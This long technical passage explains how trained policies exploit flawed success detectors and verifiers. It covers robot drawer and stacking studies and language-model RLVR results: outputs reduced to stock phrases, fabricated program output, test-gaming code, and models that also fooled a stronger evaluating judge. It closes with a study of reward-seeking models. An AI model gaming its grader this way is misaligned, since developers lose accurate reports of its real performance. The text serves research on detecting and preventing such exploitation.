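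Small samples make measured accuracy uncertain. A detector that is right about 90 of 100 clips could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 94%. The human labels also contain errors, and Wan and colleagues found that few benchmarks report how many.

Accuracy on fixed recordings is still useful. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. Average accuracy also matters most when the detector only selects from existing recordings. Du and colleagues used Flamingo to choose which demonstrations a policy should copy. The policy inserted the large gear in 30% of attempts, compared with 33% when they used the more accurate special detector.

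When a detector supplies the reward, its error rate can differ from the one measured on a test set, because the policy changes in response to the reward. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of attempts in which the arm stalls and 50% of those in which it moves the wrong object. If the test set has 98 stalled attempts and 2 with the wrong object, the detector accepts about 2 of the 100. In training, the policy soon learns not to stall, because stalling is almost never rewarded, while moving the wrong object is rewarded half the time. Once 60 of every 100 failures involve the wrong object, the same detector accepts about 30 of the 100. The policy may also find movements that are not in the test set, and the detector's error rate on those is unknown.

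Wan and colleagues found no measurements of how far a robot policy can train against a learned judge before the scores stop reflecting the task. *CriticHack* has begun to provide them. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training the policy on Robometer's scores made that mistake more common. Wan and colleagues recommend labelling attempts from the start and end of training in the same way, then reporting the detector's error on each set.

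## How policies exploit success detectors

A policy can earn steadily more reward from a success detector without ever completing its task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg. The reward came from a general vision-language model that assessed whether each attempt had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but in five runs the arm never completed the task. The model often counted an attempt as a success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

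### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose an untrained policy solves its task in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and in another 10 it makes a movement that the detector wrongly accepts as success. The detector classifies 99% of attempts correctly, but ten of every eleven rewards are for failures. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, so it reinforces the wrong movement ten times as often as the right one. Once the policy makes the wrong movement in every attempt, it receives the full reward each time, so the reward no longer favors any change.

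A policy has to come across a detector's error before it can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers for language models, describes an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. A detector can therefore have flaws that a policy never exploits, but its accuracy on a test set doesn't show which flaws those are.

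High average accuracy is not enough when a detector supplies the reward. Wan and colleagues point out that a single kind of failure can ruin training if the detector scores it highly and the policy can reach it.

### Three kinds of false positive

Some false positives are states unlike anything in the detector's training data. For example, Singh's classifier gave an odd arm position a score of 1.0 while the green object was still off its marker. VICE corrects this error by using the policy's own states as negative examples.

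Other false positives occur when the camera view hides whether the task succeeded. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a program fitted a reward function to their choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. The people watching mistook it for one, so a reward function that matched their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it too. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The arm that hid objects from the camera in Xu and Denil's experiments is another example. More labels of the same view would not help in either case, but a second camera might.

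The third kind is a coherent failure, in which the robot does something sensible that isn't the task, or does only part of it. The arm that picked up the nut and stopped is an example. Lee and colleagues describe another, in which the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it. In these cases the camera may show everything clearly, and the movements look like ordinary robot behaviour. An initial policy often fails this way already, so it doesn't have to learn a new behaviour during training.

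### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tracked one coherent failure during training. In simulation, an arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%.

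Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. In some runs, the reward was the probability of success given at the end of the attempt by Robometer, the detector from the previous section. In others, the simulator supplied the reward by measuring how far the middle drawer had opened. The experimenters then tested every trained policy on the same 512 random seeds and took the outcomes from the simulator. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

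| Source of the reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points either way, so the simulator's 1.6-point change is consistent with no change. Three more runs each with Robometer and the simulator showed the same pattern. Across all eight pairs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator.

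The success rate rose in every row, so someone watching only that rate would have concluded that the training was working. The definition of a wrong-object failure also leaves out attempts in which the arm opened both drawers. With those included, Robometer training raised the share of attempts in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer by 15.7 points, and simulator training raised it by 5.0 points.

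In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed the success test that ends an attempt in Robometer's recipe, compared with 73% of the successes. The wrong-object failures also tended to pass it earlier. Because the recipe penalizes every step, opening the wrong drawer could earn more reward than opening the right one.

To find out whether Robometer could tell the drawers apart, the experimenters scored the same recordings again with different instructions.

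| Instruction | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The second instruction should have reversed the order of the scores, but the middle drawer still scored higher, and by a wider margin. Robometer evidently detected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction specified. RoboReward had the same error.

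The experimenters also ran the policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, without training them further. Each row of the next table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the simulator's signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Robometer training raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 14.2 points over the other trained group, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The difference in success between the two groups is too small to distinguish from chance with this many trials.

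### Which outcomes training makes more common

*CriticHack* explains the results with a rule from the theory of training with a penalty. Let π₀ be the initial policy's probability distribution over whole attempts, and π the distribution after training. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on value functions, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best π, define

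π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second term is never positive and reaches 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

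Adding up all the attempts with the same outcome c gives that outcome's new share:

new share of c = old share of c × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the initial policy's attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its own average of exp(r/β) is higher than Z. When the penalty is large and training changes the policy little, this reduces to whether the outcome's average score is above the average for all attempts. An outcome can therefore become more common even if it scores below success.

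Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. The next table shows the results of the rule with a training strength 1/β of 2, assuming the score is constant within each outcome.

| Outcome | Old share (%) | Score | exp(2 × score) | Old share × exp(2 × score) | New share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
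| Success | 17.2 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47 |

Z is the sum of the fifth column, about 2.08. Successes gain 13 points and wrong-object failures gain 9, while the other failures lose 22. Most of those other failures accomplished very little, so opening any drawer looked good by comparison.

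The same shift appeared in a second drawer study, which started from a different policy and compared attempts on the same seeds before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 189 failures of other kinds became wrong-object failures and 302 became successes.

With stronger training, small differences between the high scores start to matter. In the second study, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes from the start (0.70 versus 0.63). The next table shows the percentage shares that the same simplified calculation gives for both initial policies.

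| Training strength 1/β | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 | 30 | 23 | 36 | 30 |
| 10 | 61 | 37 | 41 | 59 |
| 50 | 85 | 15 | 4 | 96 |

The first policy's successes eventually replace its wrong-object failures, while the second policy's success rate rises at first and then collapses. Scores also vary within each outcome, so in practice strong training favours whichever outcome has the most attempts near the top of the scale.

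*CriticHack* reports such a collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 noise patterns that determined its movements. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64, while successes fell from 10 to 4.

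The rule worked well in this restricted setting, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures across 26 cases. For ordinary training, it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With one reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. The rule only reweights what the initial policy already does, while real training also produces new behaviour.

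### Competing outcomes in the stacking task

An outcome sometimes has only one alternative. In a second simulated task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube also on the table. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of wrong and correct stacks.

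When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer preferred stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The experimenters used the rule to predict the outcome of three arrangements before training, and all three predictions were correct:

- With the nearly red decoy in the preferred position, they predicted more wrong stacks. The rate rose from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's signal eliminated wrong stacks.
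- With the two cubes swapped, they predicted no increase. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success reached 88%.
- With the decoy back in the preferred position but blue in half the training attempts, they again predicted no increase. Robometer could tell blue from red, and the policy made one choice of position for both colours. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success reached 84%.

A user who tested only the second arrangement would have thought Robometer was excellent at evaluating this task, because its bias toward one position happened to favor the correct cube.

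### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

The figures of 85% and 54% at the end of the previous section are values of the *AUROC*, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first drawer policy's 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures alone and 0.539 against the wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

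(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been about 0.76. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which *CriticHack* cites, proves the general result that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. *Regret* is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy, measured by the true reward. As an extreme example, suppose a detector gives every success 0.95 and every failure 0, except for one failure that it scores at 1. If that failure makes up one in 10,000 of the test attempts, the average error is small. But a policy that maximises the score will produce that failure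 every time, so its regret is as large as it can be.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the accuracy of reward models for language models with the regret of the policies they produced. More accurate models gave better policies overall, but models of similar accuracy could give quite different ones. Accuracy was more closely related to regret when the reward model only picked the best of several answers than when it supplied the reward for training.

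### Checking a detector before training

The reweighting rule suggests a test that requires no training:

1. The user runs the initial policy several hundred times.
2. A person or a simulator labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. The detector scores every attempt.
4. The user compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. In the drawer task these are all attempts, and in the stacking task they are the correct stacks. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

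The check required between 120 and 512 labelled attempts in *CriticHack*, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. It made correct predictions in all nine studies, seven of them before training. Robometer also failed the check on videos of the real arm, where it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts. All this evidence comes from one drawer task and one stacking task.

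The user also has to know which failure to look for, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The check could not have caught the odd arm position in Singh's experiment if the untrained arm never reached that position.

When a detector fails the check, training for less time only slows the problem down. The experimenters also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. This made things worse because successes also scored higher under the wrong instruction.

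### Putting the other objects back

Changing the pictures that the detector scores did work. After each attempt, the program edits the recorded simulator states to put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. It then renders the pictures again and gives them to the same detector. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new pictures show that drawer open only as far as it was at the start, the rest of the cabinet closed, and the arm pulling on nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes hardly changed.

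Training on this re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, similar to training on the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The drawer policies also did well on the real arm, with wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them.

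The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. It has no obvious equivalent for training on a real robot, where nobody can restore the drawer and film the same movement again. It also removes only the reward for moving other objects, so a detector that accepts a half-finished task would presumably still accept it. Because the detector gets no information about what happened to the other objects, it can't penalise damage to them.

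A simpler version gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The rule failed in the drawer task because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. After training with it, the policy succeeded 25 times in 512.

### Making the detector stricter

A vision-language model that judges success by answering yes or no tends to accept failed attempts. *VLAW* (2026) therefore accepts an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A higher threshold can filter out failures with borderline scores, but not those that score as high as successes. For example, when the threshold in Robometer's recipe was changed from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7, wrong-object failures still ranked above successes.

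Wan and colleagues note that a calibration holds only for attempts from the same source as the calibration data, so a threshold can also go out of date as the policy changes.

Gumbsch and colleagues make the detector stricter by rewriting its instruction. They cut a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and label each clip according to whether the task is complete by then. A second vision-language model looks at the detector's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps it if it improves

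true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

The small weight makes rejecting failures far more important than accepting successes. In a can-moving task, the method used three demonstrations and reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0, but the share of successful clips that the detector recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. An instruction that made the detector reject everything would score 1 on this formula, and the chosen instruction scored only 1.007, so the search can easily get stuck on a useless instruction. To avoid this, the program runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

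Despite the missed successes, policies trained with the new instructions did better in both sets of simulated tasks, by up to 40 points. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about as high as with a hand-written success check. But the clips come only from successful demonstrations, so the only failures they contain are unfinished attempts, and they can't reveal whether the detector would accept the wrong can. A change in lighting or camera position after the demonstrations could also make the new instructions unreliable.

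### Harder negatives and ensembles

Robometer's training pairs included videos of the wrong task, for which Liang and colleagues set the progress target to 0. A model can often judge such pairs correctly by recognising the kind of task, since opening a drawer looks very different from picking up a cup. *CriticHack* recommends *hard negatives* that show the same action on another object in the same scene, such as the upper drawer opening when the instruction names the middle one. It did not retrain Robometer on such data.

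It did test a small classifier trained for the drawer task alone. The training set had 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies that had already trained against a learned detector, so it included the failures that such training produces. In the second drawer study, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score made no measurable difference. However, each new task would need its own labels, which general detectors are meant to make unnecessary.

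An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained detectors. The reward can be their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three detectors score a strange arm position at 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2, taking the lowest score gives a reward of only 0.2, so the policy gains little from that position. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models in language-model training.

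An ensemble protects only against errors that its members don't share. Robometer and RoboReward were trained on different data, yet both scored wrong-object failures about as high as successes. Robometer's average scores were 0.61 for these failures and 0.64 for successes, and RoboReward's were 0.95 for both. Combining these two would probably not have protected the drawer policy.

### A held-out panel

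A *held-out panel* is a group of other detectors that score the policy's attempts during training but don't supply the reward or otherwise influence training. A real improvement should raise the panel's scores as well as the training detector's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a panel on language models that answered medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many of them a judge model marked as satisfied. The panel was three stronger models from different companies. At regular intervals, the experimenters took the criteria for which the model being trained had just begun to earn credit and measured how many of them all three panel models marked as unsatisfied.

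With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A separate medical benchmark supported the panel's verdict. On that benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its reward was still rising.

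For robots, Wan and colleagues propose reporting the ratio

increase in the panel's score / increase in the training detector's score.

If the training detector's average rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the panel's rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio of the panel's gain to the detector's is 0.25, so the panel confirms only a quarter of the apparent gain. No robot study that had measured this ratio was found.

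The panel can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* describes language models that learned to satisfy a judge that could reason step by step and, in doing so, also fooled the stronger judge meant to evaluate them. A panel that applies the same written criteria as the training judge also misses what those criteria leave out. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, judges that saw no criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions, even when the strong judge had supplied the reward. A panel for the drawer task would similarly need at least one member that can tell the two drawers apart, such as the simulator or a person who watches a sample of the videos.

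## Outcome-only reward for language models

Language models learn from outcomes much as robots do, except that a computer program can often judge the result. The program can compare a mathematics answer with a reference answer or run code on a suite of tests, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. For an agent that changes hotel bookings, the program can compare the final state of the booking database with the correct state. Each check is a verifier, and it usually gives the whole output a single score of 1 or 0. Researchers call this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Checking the Checkers* traces to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 model.

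A reference answer works like a goal state in which only one feature, the final answer, counts. The verifier ignores everything the model wrote before it.

### How one verdict reaches every token

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. The DeepSeek-R1 developers popularised a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

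1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. It adjusts the network to increase Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ log π(yᵢₜ | problem, earlier tokens), where yᵢₜ is token t of answer i.

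In the last formula, every token in an answer has the same advantage. If it is positive, all the answer's tokens become more likely, and if it is negative, they all become less likely. (Practical versions also limit how far one step can change the model.)

Suppose the problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, and the verifier reads the number the model puts in a box at the end.

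| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both steps right, 79.637 in the box | 1 | +1.73 |
| B. A slip in the subtraction, 79.537 in the box | 0 | −0.58 |
| C. Both steps right, but 79.673 copied into the box | 0 | −0.58 |
| D. Both steps right, 79.637 written outside the box | 0 | −0.58 |

The correct subtraction in C becomes less likely along with the copying error, and so does D, although its answer is right. Training still works because, over thousands of groups, a correct subtraction appears more often in accepted answers than in rejected ones, so it becomes more likely overall. A wrong step that makes no difference to the final answer appears equally often in both, so training does not remove it. If all four answers get the same verdict, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

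### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An early use of outcome labels for language models was to choose between answers. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Unlike the programs above, the verifier had to learn how to judge solutions. The first model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system chose the one the verifier scored highest. It got 45% of the test problems wrong.

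In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) examined how often a right answer came from sound reasoning. In their outcome-only version, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and was trained to reproduce those with the right final answer. Other versions learned from solutions written by people or from people's judgments of each step. For each version, people then checked every step of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

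| Training | Method of choosing among 96 answers | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Model trained on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a model trained on step labels | The same reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |
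| Human solutions, then rewards from a model trained on final answers | The same reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

The first two versions got about the same number of problems wrong, but the outcome-only one made more reasoning mistakes on problems it answered correctly. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in 2 days if he uses 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

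The reward model in the last row learned only from final answers, but its predictions matched people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%, so the row is not a clear exception. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in other fields, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the result than in mathematics. The figures for steps are also rough, since 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7%, if one was enough.

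Training on the verdict has since become standard. According to *Checking the Checkers*, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models. Developers have also extended it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where there may be no reference answer and another language model has to act as verifier.

### What verifiers get wrong

Programs that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones. They may reject "0.5", for example, because the reference answer is "1/2". Tests of code more often err by accepting wrong code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker program found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models used as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and some have approved an answer consisting of a single colon. Even a formal proof checker confirms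 only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one.

If errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects. Right answers then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. Right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training mostly slows down. When Ang Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on 40% of the questions, one model's final accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Another model collapsed when they flipped 30%, so the calculation is not always reliable.

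Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer that the model can learn to produce.

### Accepting any answer that contains "python"

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model that initially solved 20.6% of the problems. Training with an accurate verifier raised its true accuracy to 85.6%, while a separate run with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" lowered it to 0.6%. *Checking the Checkers* reports these two results as a drop from 85.6% to 0.6% caused by the flawed verifier.

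Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that made no mistakes and added one flaw at a time. The task was arithmetic like the sum above. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
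| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Answers with either word earned the full reward, but the model behaved differently with each. With "Certainly", it began with the word and then did the sum more or less as before. Progress stopped once nearly every answer passed, because the advantages were then 0. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up the output, giving −33.0534 for the sum above.

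To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, according to the accurate verifier, of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers are better than average. They then ran the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, including these four:

| Phrase the verifier accepts | Answers containing it before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
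|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

When a phrase accompanies good answers, it becomes more common as they do, and the model stops improving early. A phrase that accompanies bad answers can ruin the model if it is common at the start, but tends to disappear if it is rare. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering.

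The flaw also has to work reliably for training to collapse. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw at all and learned almost as well as with an accurate verifier. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that quantity depends on the accurate verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the flaw works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with "python" now gets an average reward of 0.5 and a right answer gets 1, so solving the problem is rewarded more. Early on, when only about a fifth of the answers were right, 0.5 was still above average, which may explain why learning was slightly delayed.

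The same flaw can be harmless to another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were accurate. A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can also lead to worse final results, as happened when it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both.

Rejecting right answers did less damage, even when the verifier rejected every English answer. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that kept the language detector from recognizing English. Both then improved at arithmetic.

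Using the accurate verifier at one step in ten largely prevented the early halt in progress, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step. These results come from experiments with planted flaws and one kind of arithmetic problem, although a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Some evidence comes from verifiers whose flaws nobody introduced on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* covers a study in which Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to approve stock openings. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But when Zhang (2026) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests had gaps, the training reward was too high while accuracy on better tests did not change.

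### Why shared errors are worse

These two flaws differ in how widely they apply. "Thought Process:" worked on many questions, whereas a gap in the tests for one programming task can be exploited only on that task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show why this difference could matter.

Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of all problems, and a fraction V of the model's answers pass overall. Leaving out the standard deviation, the wrong answer's advantage is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. All the problems train the same network, so making an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem, and the effects carry over equally, the total push is proportional to

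u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

With 64 problems and half of all answers passing, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one problem gets a push of 1/64 − 0.5, or about −0.48, because the other 63 problems train the model not to give it. If the verifier accepts it on all 64, the push is +0.5. The push also changes as the pass rate rises during training. For a wrong answer accepted on 60% of problems (u = 0.6), the push is upward when 40% of all answers pass and downward when 80% do.

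Real models give a particular wrong answer more often on some problems than on others. The important factors are how much of this tendency falls on problems where the verifier accepts the answer, and how strongly those problems affect one another.

Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny network that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number. Before training, wrong numbers made up about 13% of the answers that passed. If training followed the reweighting rule from the previous section exactly, this share would stay the same. When every problem had its own wrong number, the share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems shared one wrong number, the share rose to 16% and true accuracy reached 84%.

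The rise from 13% to 16% is within the margin of error, and the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, however, the shared wrong number rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the separate wrong numbers still declined. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed this difference, so the difference comes from sharing one network.

The result affects which errors a developer should fix. In another test, the verifier accepted two wrong numbers on every problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Accuracy reached 99% when the verifier stopped accepting the shared number, but 91% when it stopped accepting the separate ones instead, although both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% after either repair,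 so a developer watching it would not have noticed the difference in accuracy. Nobody has measured this effect in a full-sized language model.

### Predicting exploitation before training

The formula gives the direction of the push, but it doesn't show how long a model can train before exploitation becomes common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploit a known flaw.

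They used two versions of programming problems, each with one such flaw. In one version, the model could write its own function to test the code, and the verifier would accept the result. In the other, the model could see the example tests and write a program that only reproduced their expected outputs. One such program returned the stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for any other.

How often a model exploited the flaw before training was not enough to predict when exploitation would take over. Some models that exploited it more at first took much longer to reach the halfway point.

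SimHack instead simulates the whole run. For each problem i, it stores the probabilities Sᵢ that an answer will be correct, exploit the flaw or do neither. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary answers B from these probabilities and updates them:

new Sᵢ ∝ αᵢ(B) × Sᵢ + βᵢ(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens the existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the answers to other problems in the batch, so exploitation can spread from one problem to another, as in the multiplication experiment. The simulator learns α and β from real training runs.

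After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the predictor made predictions for eight new training set-ups of a model with 4 billion. Its estimate of the typical takeover step was off by 11.3%, and its ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

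Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training with these orders, exploitation became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, made exploitation dominant early, possibly because correct answers become rare once only hard problems are left. Sampling more answers per problem also made this happen sooner, since it gives the model more chances to discover the flaw.

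The simulator needs real runs on the same set of problems and a program that can detect exploitation in them. It can't predict the exploitation of a flaw that nobody has found. Putting the problems in a better order only delays the point at which exploitation takes over.

### Following the grader

A model can exploit a flaw out of habit, without representing the verifier at all. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, where the *grader* is whatever scores the output, including a verifier. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

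The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, since a capable model may recognise the test. They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is

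gap = (rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them).

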